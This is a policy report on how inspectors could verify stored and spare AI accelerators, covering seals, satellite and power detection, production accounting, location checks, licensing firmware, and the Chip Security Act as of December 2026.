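Sampling cannot reveal chips stored at an undeclared site, however many chips inspectors check. An operator with 10,000 boxed chips could declare 9,000, hide the rest in another town and pass every check, because inspectors choose only from the 9,000 on the list. Inspectors could also pick chips off the shelf and look them up in the register, but that would catch only unlisted chips in the building they visit.

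### Seals and cameras

A count shows what was in the store on one day. To cover the time between visits, inspectors can put tamper-evident seals on crates, which show whether anyone has opened them. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't need to count the contents again. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material.

Seals work better for racks that will wait months for a data hall than for spares. A cluster with 25 failures a day takes replacements from its storeroom every day, so inspectors would constantly be asking about broken seals. They could seal the waiting racks and only count the spares.

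Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if states let them in. The cameras would mainly show whether declared chips leave the building. A warehouse should be easier to watch than a data centre, because the chips pass through only a few doors and technicians don't constantly handle them.

Avellar and Grunewald consider physical inspections effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They suggest video tours directed by an auditor as a cheaper alternative. An operator could stage a tour or fake the video with AI, but the auditor could make staging harder by choosing a crate at random during the call.

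Inspectors also need to control the timing of their visits. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act provides for "periodic" audits but does not require random ones, so an operator could remove incriminating chips before the auditors arrived. The bill's wording would allow surprise visits, but also an audit on the same date every year.

### Satellite and power monitoring

Satellite images and electricity records reveal only chips that are running. A reserve of 10,000 H100-equivalents would amount to about 70 crated racks of Blackwell GPUs, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse with no unusual equipment on its roof.

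Even running chips are hard to find in small numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, but much harder to detect below that size.

| Facility size, in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
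| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between the other two figures |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. But most commercial buildings are small, so many small buildings still have cooling towers. Analysts would also have to recognise the tall, ground-mounted towers that large data centres use.

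The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from one classifier, which the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. But a classifier that could find half of all small facilities would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10.

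Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large facilities were in the sample or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. If it did so for 1 per cent of ordinary buildings, a search of a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. They acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

All of this assumes that operators aren't trying to hide their sites. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. An operator could generate its own electricity to stay out of utility records. If it used the grid, its steady 10-megawatt load could be mistaken for that of a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Seismic sensors can detect underground cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they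 are useful for checking a suspected site, not for searching a country.

Satellite images would also fail to show that a state had converted a conventional data centre to AI use, because the building would look much the same from outside. Inspectors would have to go inside to find the accelerators.

Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a warehouse than a data centre, because fewer people know what the warehouse contains. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. If each person who knows about a hidden stock has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 18 per cent with ten people and 98 per cent with 200.

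### Production and sales records

Production and sales records are the main check on undeclared boxed chips because they don't depend on the chips running. Inspectors can compare the number of chips that factories produced with the number that holders declare:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips declared

The same method works for one company. Suppose an operator bought 112,000 accelerators and can prove that it sold or scrapped 1,200. It should have 110,800 left. If it declares 100,000 running, 800 spares and 9,000 waiting for power, 1,000 are unaccounted for. Inspectors can't learn from the records where those 1,000 are, but they can learn whom to ask.

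Component suppliers' records provide a second count. Each Blackwell GPU has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if the memory makers supplied 80 million stacks for these GPUs, Nvidia could have made at most 10 million. The real number would be lower because packaging ruins some chips. Inspectors would need to count the scrap too, because if packaging ruined 4 per cent and the manufacturer reported 5 per cent, about 100,000 working chips could go uncounted.

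Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of monitoring to remain feasible even if the training limit falls. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than a secret data centre. Someone could still steal chips in transit, which becomes a bigger problem as fewer chips are needed for a violation.

Chips made before the agreement are harder to trace, especially if resellers or smugglers have handled them. Even a 1 per cent error in the worldwide total would be larger than most of the hidden reserves inspectors were looking for.

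### Location checks on powered chips

Inspectors who can't find a hidden store may still be able to detect its chips when someone turns them on. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem more distant than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied its key.

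Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to show which country a chip is in, but not whether it is in a declared warehouse or a nearby undeclared data centre.

A chip that sends no reply could be in storage, broken or running on a network with no outside connection. A register could list stored chips as dormant and alert inspectors when one replied. This would catch an operator that installed declared spares in a connected data hall without reporting the move, but not a secret cluster disconnected from the internet.

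Location checks are already in commercial use. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and checks their location using signal delays and data from the servers. That number is less than 5 per cent of the 2.2 million AI chips that Zitron attributes to Microsoft alone.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the free tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date. The requirement won't reveal which chips these companies have in boxes.

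### Licences to operate

A licensing system could stop a chip from running even if nobody knew where it was. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions, would check for a valid licence from a regulator and disable the chip if there was none. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 design by the researcher James Petrie that works offline, so the chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator.

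Boxed spares would have no licence. When an accelerator failed, the regulator could transfer its licence to the replacement, so the number of licences would match the declared running capacity however many spares the operator owned. An automated system could easily handle 25 transfers a day for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. A sudden request for thousands of new licences would show that someone was installing a reserve.

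Licences would work best for chips made after the system began, because existing chips would need a firmware update. Operators can update running chips, but a boxed chip keeps its old firmware until someone turns it on, and an owner who planned to use it secretly would not install the update.

Scher and Thiergart describe a hardware alternative that could be added to existing chips. A secure processor would control what the chip can do, and its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, they thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still left the details and costs of controls like this to future work.

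Congressman Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences for advanced GPUs and a check before each chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. If the bill applied only to new chips, it would not cover those already in storage.

### Power and network measurements on hot spares

Baker and colleagues propose two kinds of monitoring device that could detect undeclared work on hot spares. Power sensors measure how hard the chips are working, and network taps intercept the data that chips exchange.

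Power sensors have to be close to the chips to detect spares being put to work. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If an idle one draws 100 watts, 200 hot spares that start working would add up to 120 kilowatts to the load of a 10-megawatt data centre, an increase of about 1 per cent that normal variation could hide. A sensor on one eight-GPU server would show a jump from less than 1 kilowatt to more than 5.

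Meta's racks with eight idle GPUs already run close to their power limit, so even a sensor on each rack could miss the change if those GPUs were put to use. Inspectors would need a sensor on each tray.

High power use shows that a spare chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone could identify jobs if a state were trying to disguise them. They think identification might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn how declared jobs appear in the measurements. Network taps would help, because training creates constant traffic between servers, while a test of a single server creates little.

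An agreement could simplify the task by requiring operators to declare a hot spare as running whenever it does other work. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the remaining spares were idle, rather than identify every job. Baker and colleagues still list suitable sensors and taps, and the software to analyse their data, among the problems researchers need to solve.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

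The Chip Security Act could make some of these checks compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. In July, Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill (Senator Jim Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion in the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text of the bill could appear within days. Congress still had to pass the bill.

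A June version of the act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report which checks it plans to propose, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final, though the text could still change. If the act became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to use any of the checks until December 2027. Rehman considers this far too slow and notes that the original bill allowed 180 days.

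Under one of the permitted checks, an American company could periodically confirm that all its chips were accounted for, but only if it kept continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal. It would have to do the repairs itself or supervise them directly, so a company that sent broken boards to an independent depot might have to change how it handled repairs or use a different check.

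The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS, the export control agency, when a check could not rule out that a chip had been diverted. Under the weaker June version, the rule "may include" that duty. Every boxed spare would fail a signal-based check, so the March wording could have given BIS a list of stored chips abroad, along with many false alarms.

Both versions would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it would help verify a future treaty. The record would be particularly useful for stored chips because it would not depend on a signal. The June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to chips, so a licensing system would probably need a separate law, such as the one Foster plans.

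### Cost, secrecy and tampering

Sampling costs little compared with the value of the chips. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a Congressional Budget Office estimate, puts the average cost of an additional BIS employee at $240,000 a year. At that rate, the 780 hours of checks for a limit of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $94,000, plus travel. Checks on running chips would cost more if they interrupted the chips' work.

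The same estimate puts BIS's costs under the act at $12 million through 2031, which would pay for about ten people to write rules, process licences and prepare reports, but not for inspections around the world. The estimate also leaves out what exporters would spend to meet new licence conditions, because US law does not count those conditions as mandates. Avellar and Grunewald warn that BIS would be short of resources even with the $450 million budget requested for 2027. They suggest using accredited private auditors, but the United States has no accreditation system for them yet.

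Secrecy is less of an obstacle for stored chips than for running ones, but operators might still object to revealing where they keep all their stock. For each entry in the register, they could give inspectors a cryptographic hash, a code that commits the operator to the entry without revealing it. Inspectors would choose hashes at random, and the operator would disclose only the matching entries. Network taps are more sensitive, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices, and they want the analysis to keep models and code confidential.

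Tampering is the most serious objection to checks built into chips. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the private key the main security problem for location checks, since anyone with the key could answer the check from another location. An attacker with a hidden store of chips would have plenty of time to extract the keys. If each chip has its own key and extracting it takes a technician one working day, ten technicians would need about four and a half years for 10,000 chips. A firmware flaw would be much worse if the same attack worked on every chip.

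Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check can be valuable even if someone can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. This argument works for smugglers, who need to make a profit, but a government might be willing to pay. Governments may also distrust security features made in a rival country, especially features that could shut down chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

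They also recommend combining independent methods so that a violator has to defeat all of them. If three methods each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch 94 per cent. Combining methods helps less with boxed chips, because location signals, power sensors and network taps all miss them for the same reason.
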